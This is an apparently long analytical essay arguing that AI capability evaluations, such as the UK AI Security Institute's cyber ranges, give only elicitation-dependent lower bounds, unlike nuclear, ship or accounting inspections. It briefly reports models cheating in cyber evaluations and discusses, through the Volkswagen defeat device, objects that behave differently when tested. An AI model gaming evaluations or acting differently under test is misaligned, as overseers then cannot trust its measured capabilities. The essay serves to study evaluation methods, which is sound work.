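# Why AI capabilities cannot be inspected like physical facilities: results that depend on elicitation

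## Background: inspecting facilities and testing AI models

Developers and governments run capability evaluations, which test whether AI models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many proposals for governing AI rely on these evaluations much as arms control relies on inspections of nuclear plants. An independent party would go in, take measurements, and report whether the operator has followed the rules. The main objection to this comparison is that inspectors and evaluators measure different kinds of things.

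An inspector in a plutonium store weighs a container, measures what is inside, and compares the results with the operator's records. The plutonium has a certain mass whether or not anyone weighs it. A second inspector with a different scale should get the same figure, within a margin of error that both can state beforehand.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could take over a company's network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test, a simulated network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. But AISI first had to decide how much computing the model could use in each attempt,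 and it chose a generous amount. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's follow-up from that summer, reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones on less than about a third of that amount, so under a limit that low, Mythos Preview would have failed all ten attempts.

### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, billions of numbers or more, determine how the function behaves. Developers set the weights by training the model on huge amounts of data, then store them in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. An inspector could check the file's size or confirm that two copies match, but nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the model can break into a computer network, so somebody has to run the model to find out.

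A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to work from. Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The inference budget is the computing that a model may use while working on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, because each extra token requires more computing. AISI estimates that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

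On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step, perhaps thousands of times in a row. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. It changes the model's weights, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a model then tests a slightly different model from the one they received. An evaluator might do this to stop the model from refusing requests, or to train it on an unfamiliar kind of task.

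Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to perform as well as it can, including the prompts, tools, scaffold, budget, repeated attempts and fine-tuning.

### What happens in a capability evaluation

Evaluators start with a harm they worry about and look for tasks that can stand in for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that treating the tasks as stand-ins is already an assumption, because real-world attacks aren't drawn from a standard set of test questions. In cybersecurity, the simplest stand-in is a capture-the-flag challenge, where the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network where an attack requires many such steps in sequence. Good ranges take a long time to build. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest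 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest one, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

The evaluator also needs access to the model. A developer may let outsiders only send prompts and read the answers (black-box access), may add a limited view of the model's internal workings (grey-box), or may open up everything, including the chance to fine-tune the model (white-box). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale and finds that outsiders often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

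Developers train their released models to refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a refusal is poor evidence of what a model can do. AISI therefore ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results should not be taken to represent the models in public use.

The evaluator then chooses how to elicit the model's capabilities. This involves writing the prompts, picking or building a scaffold, deciding which tools the model gets, and setting limits, which may apply to steps, tokens, time or money. In its report on a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI (2024), the American counterpart of the British institute, gave separate sections to the design of the agent, the number of attempts and their cost, and the settings that control how the model picks its next token. AISI explains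 that limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and that using them means assuming a larger budget would not have changed the outcome much.

The model now works alone, usually several times, because it can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. AISI gave each model five runs of up to 50 million tokens in its harder capture-the-flag tests. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Scoring is easy when the task has a clear end, since the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

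Someone should then read the transcripts to see what the models did. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests and found, among other things, refusals and tool-use errors. Reading transcripts can change how a score is interpreted. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Successful runs need the same scrutiny, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

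A result is the score measured in one evaluation under one protocol. The protocol is the full set of test conditions: the tasks, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring. A capability, by contrast, is what the model can achieve on a kind of task under the best elicitation available within a stated effort. The elicitation gap is the difference between a result and what better elicitation would have obtained from the same model.

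### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves, before anyone outside sees the model. OpenAI, for example, describes an evaluation of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) that can block even internal use. Such arrangements may not last. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has dismantled the team that judged whether its models had become too dangerous.

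Britain and the United States both have well-established government bodies that test AI models. Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Its position has since become less clear. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that the White House had drawn the center's officials into an informal reporting line. The report calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently meaning the same body. ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story,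 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Outside government, the independent organisation METR is known for rating software tasks by how long a skilled human needs to finish them and measuring how long a task each model can complete. Irregular is a security company that works with developers to test their models. For example, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving attacks on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

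Decisions about AI models depend on numbers like these. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a rule requires safeguards, delay or refusal. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this threshold. By September it had concluded that the model had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports this conclusion, says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and initially restricts the most advanced cyber abilities to a small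 group of testers.

Public rules also encourage outside testing, but only weakly. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means in practice. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers may decline to take part, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government has not released the text.

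### The "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. The IAEA is the United Nations body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Its AI equivalent would be an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. A month later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The legal site Lawfare noted that scholars had taken up the model too.

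Versions of the proposal differ. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage describes a body that would know where the largest data centres are, inspect them to make sure that nobody is removing chips or model weights, and audit the AI systems that developers train or run there. This gives one body two quite different jobs. Counting chips in a building resembles weighing plutonium, while an audit of what an AI system can do resembles AISI's test with The Last Ones.

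The idea still had support in 2026. *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit* (Kalak, 2026) reports that Altman repeated the call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In May, OpenAI backed a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). In September, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in the Time article *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the record on nuclear weapons and infectious diseases shows the world can govern AI too. The same month, in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for restraint by leaders at the UN but asked for practical solutions.

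Researchers have begun to examine how existing verification methods could apply to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could be used this way. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) looks at arms control more broadly. It begins with the thirty American inspectors who lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left.

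The agency is still only a proposal. In October the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that it was unlikely to be created because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. His objection concerns whether inspectors could find the models. The argument below assumes they have access to a model and concerns what they could learn from testing it.

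### The argument in five premises

1. A physical inspection measures a fact that does not depend on the inspector, apart from a known error. The plutonium has its mass before anyone arrives. Skill and equipment affect how close the reading comes to that mass, and inspectors can say in advance how far off they are likely to be.

2. A result about a model depends on elicitation. Change the prompt, the scaffold or the budget, and the same weights can give a different score, as a smaller token allowance would have done on The Last Ones.

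3. Nobody knows the best elicitation. An evaluator can try ten scaffolds and keep the best of them, but an eleventh might do better. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that no principled method exists for telling whether an evaluator has drawn out all that a model can do.

4. So a result is only a lower bound on the capability, that is, a value which the capability is known to reach or exceed. Write *s*(*e*) for the score that a model gets under elicitation *e*, and *C* for its capability, the highest score that any elicitation within the stated effort would produce. Leaving luck and cheating aside, *s*(*e*) ≤ *C* for whatever *e* the evaluator happened to use, and the elicitation gap is *C* − *s*(*e*). The inequality alone would do little harm. A scale that reads low by at most ten grams also gives a lower bound, and adding ten grams turns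 it into an upper bound, a value that the true weight is known not to exceed. With a model, by premise 3, nobody knows how much to add. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all. AISI makes a narrower claim, that a score is a lower bound if it was still rising with budget when the test stopped.

5. So pass/fail rules and comparisons between evaluators lose their usual meaning. Suppose a rule allows the release of any model that scores below a threshold. A model can score below it while its capability lies above it, and the pass then records only that this evaluator, with this protocol, did not get the model over the line. Or suppose that two evaluators report different scores for one model. If two inspectors disagreed about a container of plutonium by more than their stated errors, at least one of them would have made a mistake. Two evaluators can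 disagree by a wide margin and each have measured correctly.

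## What plant, ship and account inspections measure

Whether Premise 1 holds depends on which part of an inspection it describes. It is plainly true of weighing a container of plutonium. But inspectors also search for hidden buildings, decide which ships look dangerous and judge whether a bank letter is genuine, and much of that work looks more like testing an AI model than like weighing something.

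### Measurands, errors and standards

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body run by eight international organisations, maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement. JCGM (2012) defines the measurand as the quantity that someone intends to measure. Specifying it includes stating any conditions that affect its value. Steel expands as it warms, for example, so the length of a steel rod has to be specified at a particular temperature. If that temperature is 20 °C, anyone who measures the rod at 23 °C has to correct the reading.

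Measurement error is the measured value minus a reference value. Part of it is random and varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. Repetition shows how large this part is, and averaging reduces it. The rest is systematic. A scale that reads ten grams low will do so every time, so repeating the weighing doesn't reveal the error. To find it, the owner has to weigh a standard, an object whose mass is already known. That standard was itself checked against a more accurate one, which was checked in the same way. JCGM calls a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty. A traceable result can still contain a mistake or be too imprecise for its purpose.

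Some quantities are defined by the procedure used to measure them. JCGM's examples include the Rockwell hardness of a metal and the octane number of a fuel. A different hardness test gives a different number for the same piece of steel, and neither number is wrong. So a physical measurement can depend on its protocol and still be valid, as long as everyone agrees on the protocol and nobody takes the number to measure something more general.

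### Plutonium in a plant

Nuclear inspectors know before they arrive how big a loss of material they are looking for. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, inspectors check the books by calculating the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

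MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

Here *PB* is the stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *PE* is the stock the operator measures at the end. In a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. With powders and liquids, MUF is almost never zero, because every term contains measurement error and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore check whether MUF is bigger than error alone would explain.

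The IAEA publishes the measurement uncertainty it expects for each type of plant, as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. Because the uncertainty grows with the amount of material, the same loss is harder to detect at a larger plant. Suppose inspectors at a reprocessing plant close the balance once a year and set their alarm so that normal measurement error would trigger it 1% of the time. If the plant handles 80 kg of plutonium a year, one standard deviation is 0.8 kg, and a missing 8 kg would almost certainly trigger the alarm. At 800 kg a year, the same loss would trigger it about 9% of the time. At 8 tonnes a year, the chance is about 1.3%, slightly above the false-alarm rate.

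Material accountancy is a poor test at a very large plant, where it can't alone rule out the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium. The IAEA acknowledges that detection is weak where inventories or throughputs are very large. Its agreements therefore allow for continuous inspection at plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But inspectors can calculate how weak the test is before they run it.

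They can do the same when they check a store by sampling. Detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds a thing of a stated size if it is there. To choose how many items to check, the IAEA uses the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

and rounds up. *N* is the number of items, *β* is the chance of missing the theft that the inspectors will accept, and *D* is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty. Take 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Stealing 8 kg means emptying four of them. For a 90% chance of catching this, inspectors must check 44 containers. For 50% they need 16, and for 20% only 6.

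A cleverer thief would take 80 g from every container. Any container the inspectors picked would then have something missing, but only a precise instrument would show a shortfall of 4%. The IAEA therefore divides a sample among several methods, some suited to finding empty containers and others to finding small shortfalls. Skill matters here because poor technique or the wrong instrument lowers the chance of noticing the loss.

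The error figures come largely from many past inspections in which operators and inspectors measured the same items. The IAEA uses the differences between their readings to estimate each side's random and systematic errors. It also checks the accuracy of operators' equipment by having them measure standards.

### A ship's hull and a ship's condition

The thickness of a steel plate is about as simple as a measurement gets. A surveyor typically checks an ultrasonic gauge on a block of known thickness, then holds it against the plate. The code for surveying bulk carriers and oil tankers is printed in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 101st session* (2019) from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Under the code, each part of the structure has a renewal thickness, and the owner must replace steel that is thinner. As a safety margin, on ships built to the classification societies'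 common rules, steel within half a millimetre above that limit counts as substantially corroded, and the surveyor must extend the survey.

Surveyors don't gauge every square centimetre of a ship. The code sets a minimum extent, requires the surveyor to examine some parts from within arm's reach, and leaves it partly to the surveyor's judgement which areas are likely to lose thickness quickly. Safety often depends on the thinnest spot, and, gauge error aside, that spot is at least as thin as the thinnest reading. The reading is therefore an upper bound on the minimum thickness, whereas an AI evaluation gives a lower bound on capability, but in both cases a less thorough search gives a more reassuring answer.

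Port state control, in which officers board foreign ships in harbour, depends on the inspector even more. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports that officers from a group of mostly European maritime authorities made 16,474 inspections in 2025, found deficiencies in 60% of them, and detained ships in 4.18%. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the equivalent group in Asia and the Pacific made 35,546 inspections and found deficiencies in 65%. These percentages can't show whether ships in Asia and the Pacific are in worse condition, or whether officers there are stricter or choose ships differently.

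The same goes for changes over time. The European detention rate is well above its level before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU has looked for a particular area of non-compliance behind the rise and found none. It says the rise may be a sign of falling standards, which is reasonable, but better targeting of bad ships would also push the rate up. The group runs seminars and training to make its officers inspect in the same way, which suggests they don't yet do so. An officer can simply check whether a fire door closes, but has to judge whether a ship with six faults should stay in port. Sending a second officer, who doesn't know the first one's decision, aboard the same ship would measure the error in that judgement.

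### A set of accounts

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Some entries, such as a bank balance on 31 December, are as definite as the amount of plutonium in a plant. Others are estimates, such as how much of a company's lending won't be repaid, and two competent accountants can defend different figures. JCGM would call part of this difference definitional uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains because the definition of a quantity leaves some detail open.

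Auditors look for material errors, those large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts, rather than every error. A common rule of thumb for materiality starts at about 5% of pre-tax profit. Like the 8 kg of plutonium, this fixes in advance the size of error the search is for. Auditors also use samples. If an auditor picks 60 invoices at random from a very large pile and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pile are wrong. This is the kind of upper bound that Barnett and Thiergart argue AI evaluations cannot provide. It depends on the auditor being able to draw from the whole pile and recognise a bad invoice on sight.

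The arithmetic doesn't account for convincing forgeries. International auditing standards therefore require only "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and they don't define it as a percentage. The auditor's skill matters a great deal, especially the willingness to doubt a document that looks fine.

### Cases that count against the premise

While IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After discoveries of this kind, the agency set out in 1993 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Completeness is much harder to check, because the sampling formula depends on *N*, the number of items on the list, and a hidden plant is not on the list. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with clean cotton and look for particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. These particles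 may show that someone has enriched uranium nearby, but inspectors can find them only on the surfaces they wipe.

When the IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it is reporting in part that it looked and saw no indication of anything hidden. The value of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly it looked, and the agency gives no margin of error. It says it can't give absolute assurance, and it limits its conclusions to what its inspectors could check. In one year in the early 2020s, according to Hiroshima for Peace, it concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For another 60, it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed, and its conclusion covered only the declared material. For India, Israel and Pakistan, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports an even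 narrower conclusion, covering only the items under safeguards.

"We found no secret enrichment plant" and "we found no prompt that gets the model to do this" both report a search that found nothing, which doesn't prove there was nothing to find. Ship inspections can miss things too. The Paris MoU warns of substandard vessels that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so are never inspected.

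Audits fail in a different way, because auditors can rely on false evidence about a definite quantity. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The audit firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In 2009 the founder of Satyam, an Indian software company, confessed that around a billion dollars of its cash was fictitious, which its auditors had also missed. Cash in a bank is about as definite as any quantity in accounting, and the amount did not depend on the auditor. The well-known remedy was to confirm the balance directly with the bank. These cases show that an inspector can be badly wrong about a fixed fact. They weaken premise 1 less than they first seem to, although they refute any version of it in which the error is always known.

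Volkswagen is the most awkward case. Regulators ran its diesel cars through a set driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory and measured the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The engine software detected these tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on during the tests and down on the road. When researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars with portable instruments on board, one model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating, and Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

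The laboratories had correctly measured emissions under test conditions. Even with perfectly calibrated instruments, a second laboratory running the same test would have got the same low figure. But the public cared about emissions on the road, and the software had made those different from emissions in the test. Only a change of conditions exposed the difference, and repeating the test never would have. Emissions are part of how a car behaves, and an object that behaves can behave differently when someone is testing it. Plutonium can't, but people can still deceive inspectors about it. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

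### A difference of kind or of degree

Premise 1 should cover only cases where inspectors measure a quantity specified in advance, in a place they can list and reach. The quantity's value then doesn't depend on the inspectors, who can estimate their error by repeating the measurement and checking their instruments against standards. Examples are the plutonium in a declared store, the thickness of a plate at a marked spot and the cash in a named account. The premise should exclude objects designed to pass the test and searches for undeclared items.

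One can argue that AI differs from physical facilities only in degree. Physical inspection regimes are worth having despite one-sided searches and cheating devices. A score under a fixed protocol is also a legitimate measurement, much like a Rockwell hardness number or the rating of a safe by how long it resists a skilled burglar with listed tools. The random error can be calculated too. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate under those conditions runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI could narrow this wide interval by running more attempts.

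The argument that the difference is one of kind begins with the elicitation gap, which those extra attempts would leave out. The gap behaves like a systematic error. A laboratory can find such an error by buying and measuring a certified standard, such as a plutonium sample. Evaluators have no agreed reference model whose full capability is known by some route other than elicitation, so they have nothing comparable to calibrate their methods against.

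A ship's hull has a finite surface, so a surveyor with enough time could gauge all of it. A country is too big for that, so the IAEA's analysts work out the plausible technical routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. Physics and engineering limit what a hidden programme can look like, because each route requires particular materials, equipment and processes. Nobody has a comparable theory of which prompts, tools or training would bring out an ability in a model.

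Judging by these inspections, the one-sided search is a large difference between AI evaluations and physical inspections, but one of degree. The lack of a standard is closer to a difference of kind, at least for now. It reflects what researchers don't yet know about models. A way to predict a model's best performance without eliciting it would serve the same purpose as the certified sample does for plutonium.

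## What it means for a model to have a capability

An inspector in a plutonium store measures mass in kilograms, a unit nobody disputes, but people who test AI models have no agreed definition of a capability. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, observe that researchers usually credit a model with a capability when it does well on a collection of tasks that seem to need it. Someone else then finds a surprising failure, or shows that the model took a shortcut, and the argument continues informally. A rule about dangerous capabilities needs a firmer standard for deciding whether a model has one.

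### A definition with the effort written in

Premise 4 used *C* for a model's capability but left the effort out of the notation. To write it in, let *S*(*M*, *e*) be the expected score of a model *M* under elicitation *e*, meaning its average over so many runs that luck cancels out. Let *E*(*b*) be the set of elicitation methods open to someone with effort *b*. Effort covers whatever is scarce, such as money, tokens, time, skilled staff, training data and access to the weights. The model's capability is then

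*C*(*M*, *b*) = the maximum of *S*(*M*, *e*) over all *e* in *E*(*b*)

Suppose a budget of $1,000 covers any one of three methods of eliciting a model, with expected scores of 20%, 35% and 50%. The model's capability at $1,000 is 50%, even if the only evaluator picks the first method and reports 20%. Raising the budget to $10,000 makes a fourth method affordable. If that method's expected score is 70%, the capability rises to 70%. If it is 10%, the capability stays at 50%, because the 50% method is still available. So *C* can't fall as *b* grows, because a larger budget only adds options.

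A particular method can still get worse with a larger budget. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this can happen with voting, where a model answers a question many times and the evaluator takes the most common answer. On a test of yes-or-no questions, for example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. With one answer per question, it would score 65%. Voting over three answers would raise this to 66%, but voting over eleven would lower it to 62%, because the majority answer on the harder half would be wrong more often. An evaluator whose budget allows eleven answers can stop at three, and *C* assumes that they would.

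Once *b* is fixed, a test's result still depends on the tester, but *C*(*M*, *b*) doesn't, just as the mass of plutonium doesn't depend on the inspector. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make a similar distinction between competence and performance. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps that ability even when distraction or bad light makes him fail. Premise 2 is therefore about results, and a model can have a definite capability at a stated effort. The difficulty is in premise 3, because nobody can list and try everything in *E*(*b*).

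### Capability at no stated effort

People often speak of "the" capability of a model without stating *b*. In JCGM's terms, this is an incompletely specified measurand, like the length of a steel rod at no stated temperature. The omission is more serious in AI evaluation, because there is no conventional *b* to assume and a bigger budget can turn failure into success. For the rod, engineers can assume a conventional temperature, and a few degrees change the length by only a few thousandths of a percent.

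Defining a model's capability as its best score under unlimited effort would make nearly every model capable of nearly everything. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular text of 100 tokens is about 1 in 10^470. Because that chance is not zero, UNIFORM could write a working computer virus if it had unlimited attempts and someone to spot the right one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, raise the same difficulty for real language models, which give some probability to a vast number of texts. They therefore count only what a model can practically produce on a finite budget.

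Effort also has several components, including money and access to the weights. A student may have the weights but no money, while a criminal gang may have plenty of money but access only through a chat window. Each can use methods that the other can't, so we can't tell from the rule that *C* never falls with effort which of them could get more out of the model. AISI proposes replacing the single score with a capability curve, which plots a model's score against its inference budget. Inference budget is only one component of *b*, so the evaluator still has to state the others.

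A claim about a model's capability should include the date it was made. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, everyone with $1,000 can use it, so the model's capability at that budget can rise years after its weights stopped changing.

### One success in twenty

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at a task. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@*k*, is 1 − 0.95^*k*. This is about 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. An evaluator could therefore report the model's capability as 5%, 40% or 92%, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

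If someone can tell when an attempt has worked, all three figures are right, each for a different level of effort. A hacker breaking into a server knows when the break-in has succeeded, so a hacker who can pay for fifty attempts has a 92% chance of getting in. AISI discusses a related measure that Irregular proposed, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $100 an attempt, this model would cost an average of $2,000 per success.

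Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a success. If a model produces a working chemical recipe 5% of the time, a user who asks for fifty may get two or three that work, but picking one at random still gives a 5% chance of success. Testing each recipe in a laboratory might take weeks.

The two figures can be far apart. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the number of answers per problem from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the method for choosing among those answers still picked a correct one for about 38% of problems. The difference, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the generation-verification gap, grew to about 31 percentage points.

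Most real checkers catch some wrong answers and miss others. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the user acts on the first answer it accepts. In 1,000 attempts by the 5% model, the checker would accept 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones. An accepted answer would then be right only 34% of the time, however many attempts the user makes. If the checker accepted only one wrong answer in a hundred, this would rise to 84%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, makes the general point that more attempts bring more success only if a verifier can find the rare correct answers. Building a good checker is therefore part of elicitation.

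A failed attempt can also make later ones less likely to succeed. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, and an attacker who gets only one try has a 5% chance of success, however large the budget.

The arithmetic assumes that the model has the same 5% chance on every task. On a test of 100 tasks, one model might have a 5% chance on each, while another always solves the same five and never solves the rest. Both would score 5% with a single attempt per task, but after fifty attempts per task the first would have solved about 92 tasks and the second still only five. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training may raise a model's success on the first attempt while shrinking the set of problems it can solve in 256 attempts, so a ranking of models by capability has to specify the number of attempts.

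Other definitions would give the 5% model no credit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if its chance of success exceeds a set level, which rules out lucky guesses. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over many prompts and requires it to survive small changes of wording. Both definitions suit people who want a dependable assistant, but they are much less suitable for an evaluator worried about attackers. An attacker who finds the one prompt that works will keep using it, even though that prompt would barely raise the average. The maximum over prompts is therefore a better measure of danger, although it makes models look more capable than most users will find them.

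### Time pressure, training, scaffolds and manuals

An expert translator who has thirty seconds to translate a long contract will do it poorly, but nobody would conclude that she can't translate. Her capability is low with thirty seconds and high with an afternoon, and the thirty-second result is the useful one for somebody who needs an answer that quickly. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task is in a similar position, except that people know roughly how long a translator needs and have no such shared expectation for a model.

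Fine-tuning is harder to judge, because it may reveal a skill that the model already had or teach it a new one, and a big jump in the score could come from either. Li and Liu analyse a common kind of training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In theory, this multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(Δ*R*/*β*), where Δ*R* is the difference in reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time, Δ*R* is 1 and *β* is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which raises the success rate to 96%. Yet the original model already had about a 63% chance of finding that answer at least once in a thousand attempts. If the answer's probability had started at exactly zero, it would have stayed there. Li and Liu therefore check whether the original model already produces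 the behaviour when it gets many more attempts.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning. They measure how much information the model absorbs from the training data. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples. They add up these differences to get the total information absorbed.

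Two models can learn to answer the same yes-or-no questions at different speeds. Both start by guessing, an error of one bit per question, and end with no errors. If the first masters the task after 10 examples, it has absorbed about 10 bits, while if the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, it has absorbed about 500. The first model is more likely to have had the skill already, though a model without the skill could also learn a very simple rule quickly.

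The boundary between having a capability and lacking it may not be sharp. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the identifiers of medical terms. The best predictor of how fast the model learned an identifier was whether it already held the information but didn't reliably give it as its answer.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training only a small random share of a model's parameters, then comparing how well the model picks up a behaviour with how well control models of similar size do. Researchers believe the controls lack the behaviour, but the method's weak point is that they have no model certified to lack it against which to check that belief.

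*C*(*M*, *b*) includes both revealed and taught skills, provided that *b* includes the training data and the access needed to use it. The distinction still matters for working out who could get the skill. Donoway and colleagues note that bringing out a hidden skill may take very little data and computing, so people with few resources could do it. To teach a model a skill, someone must already have the necessary information. If a government laboratory could get a model to design a weapon only by fine-tuning it on secret designs, the result would show little about what a terrorist without those designs could do.

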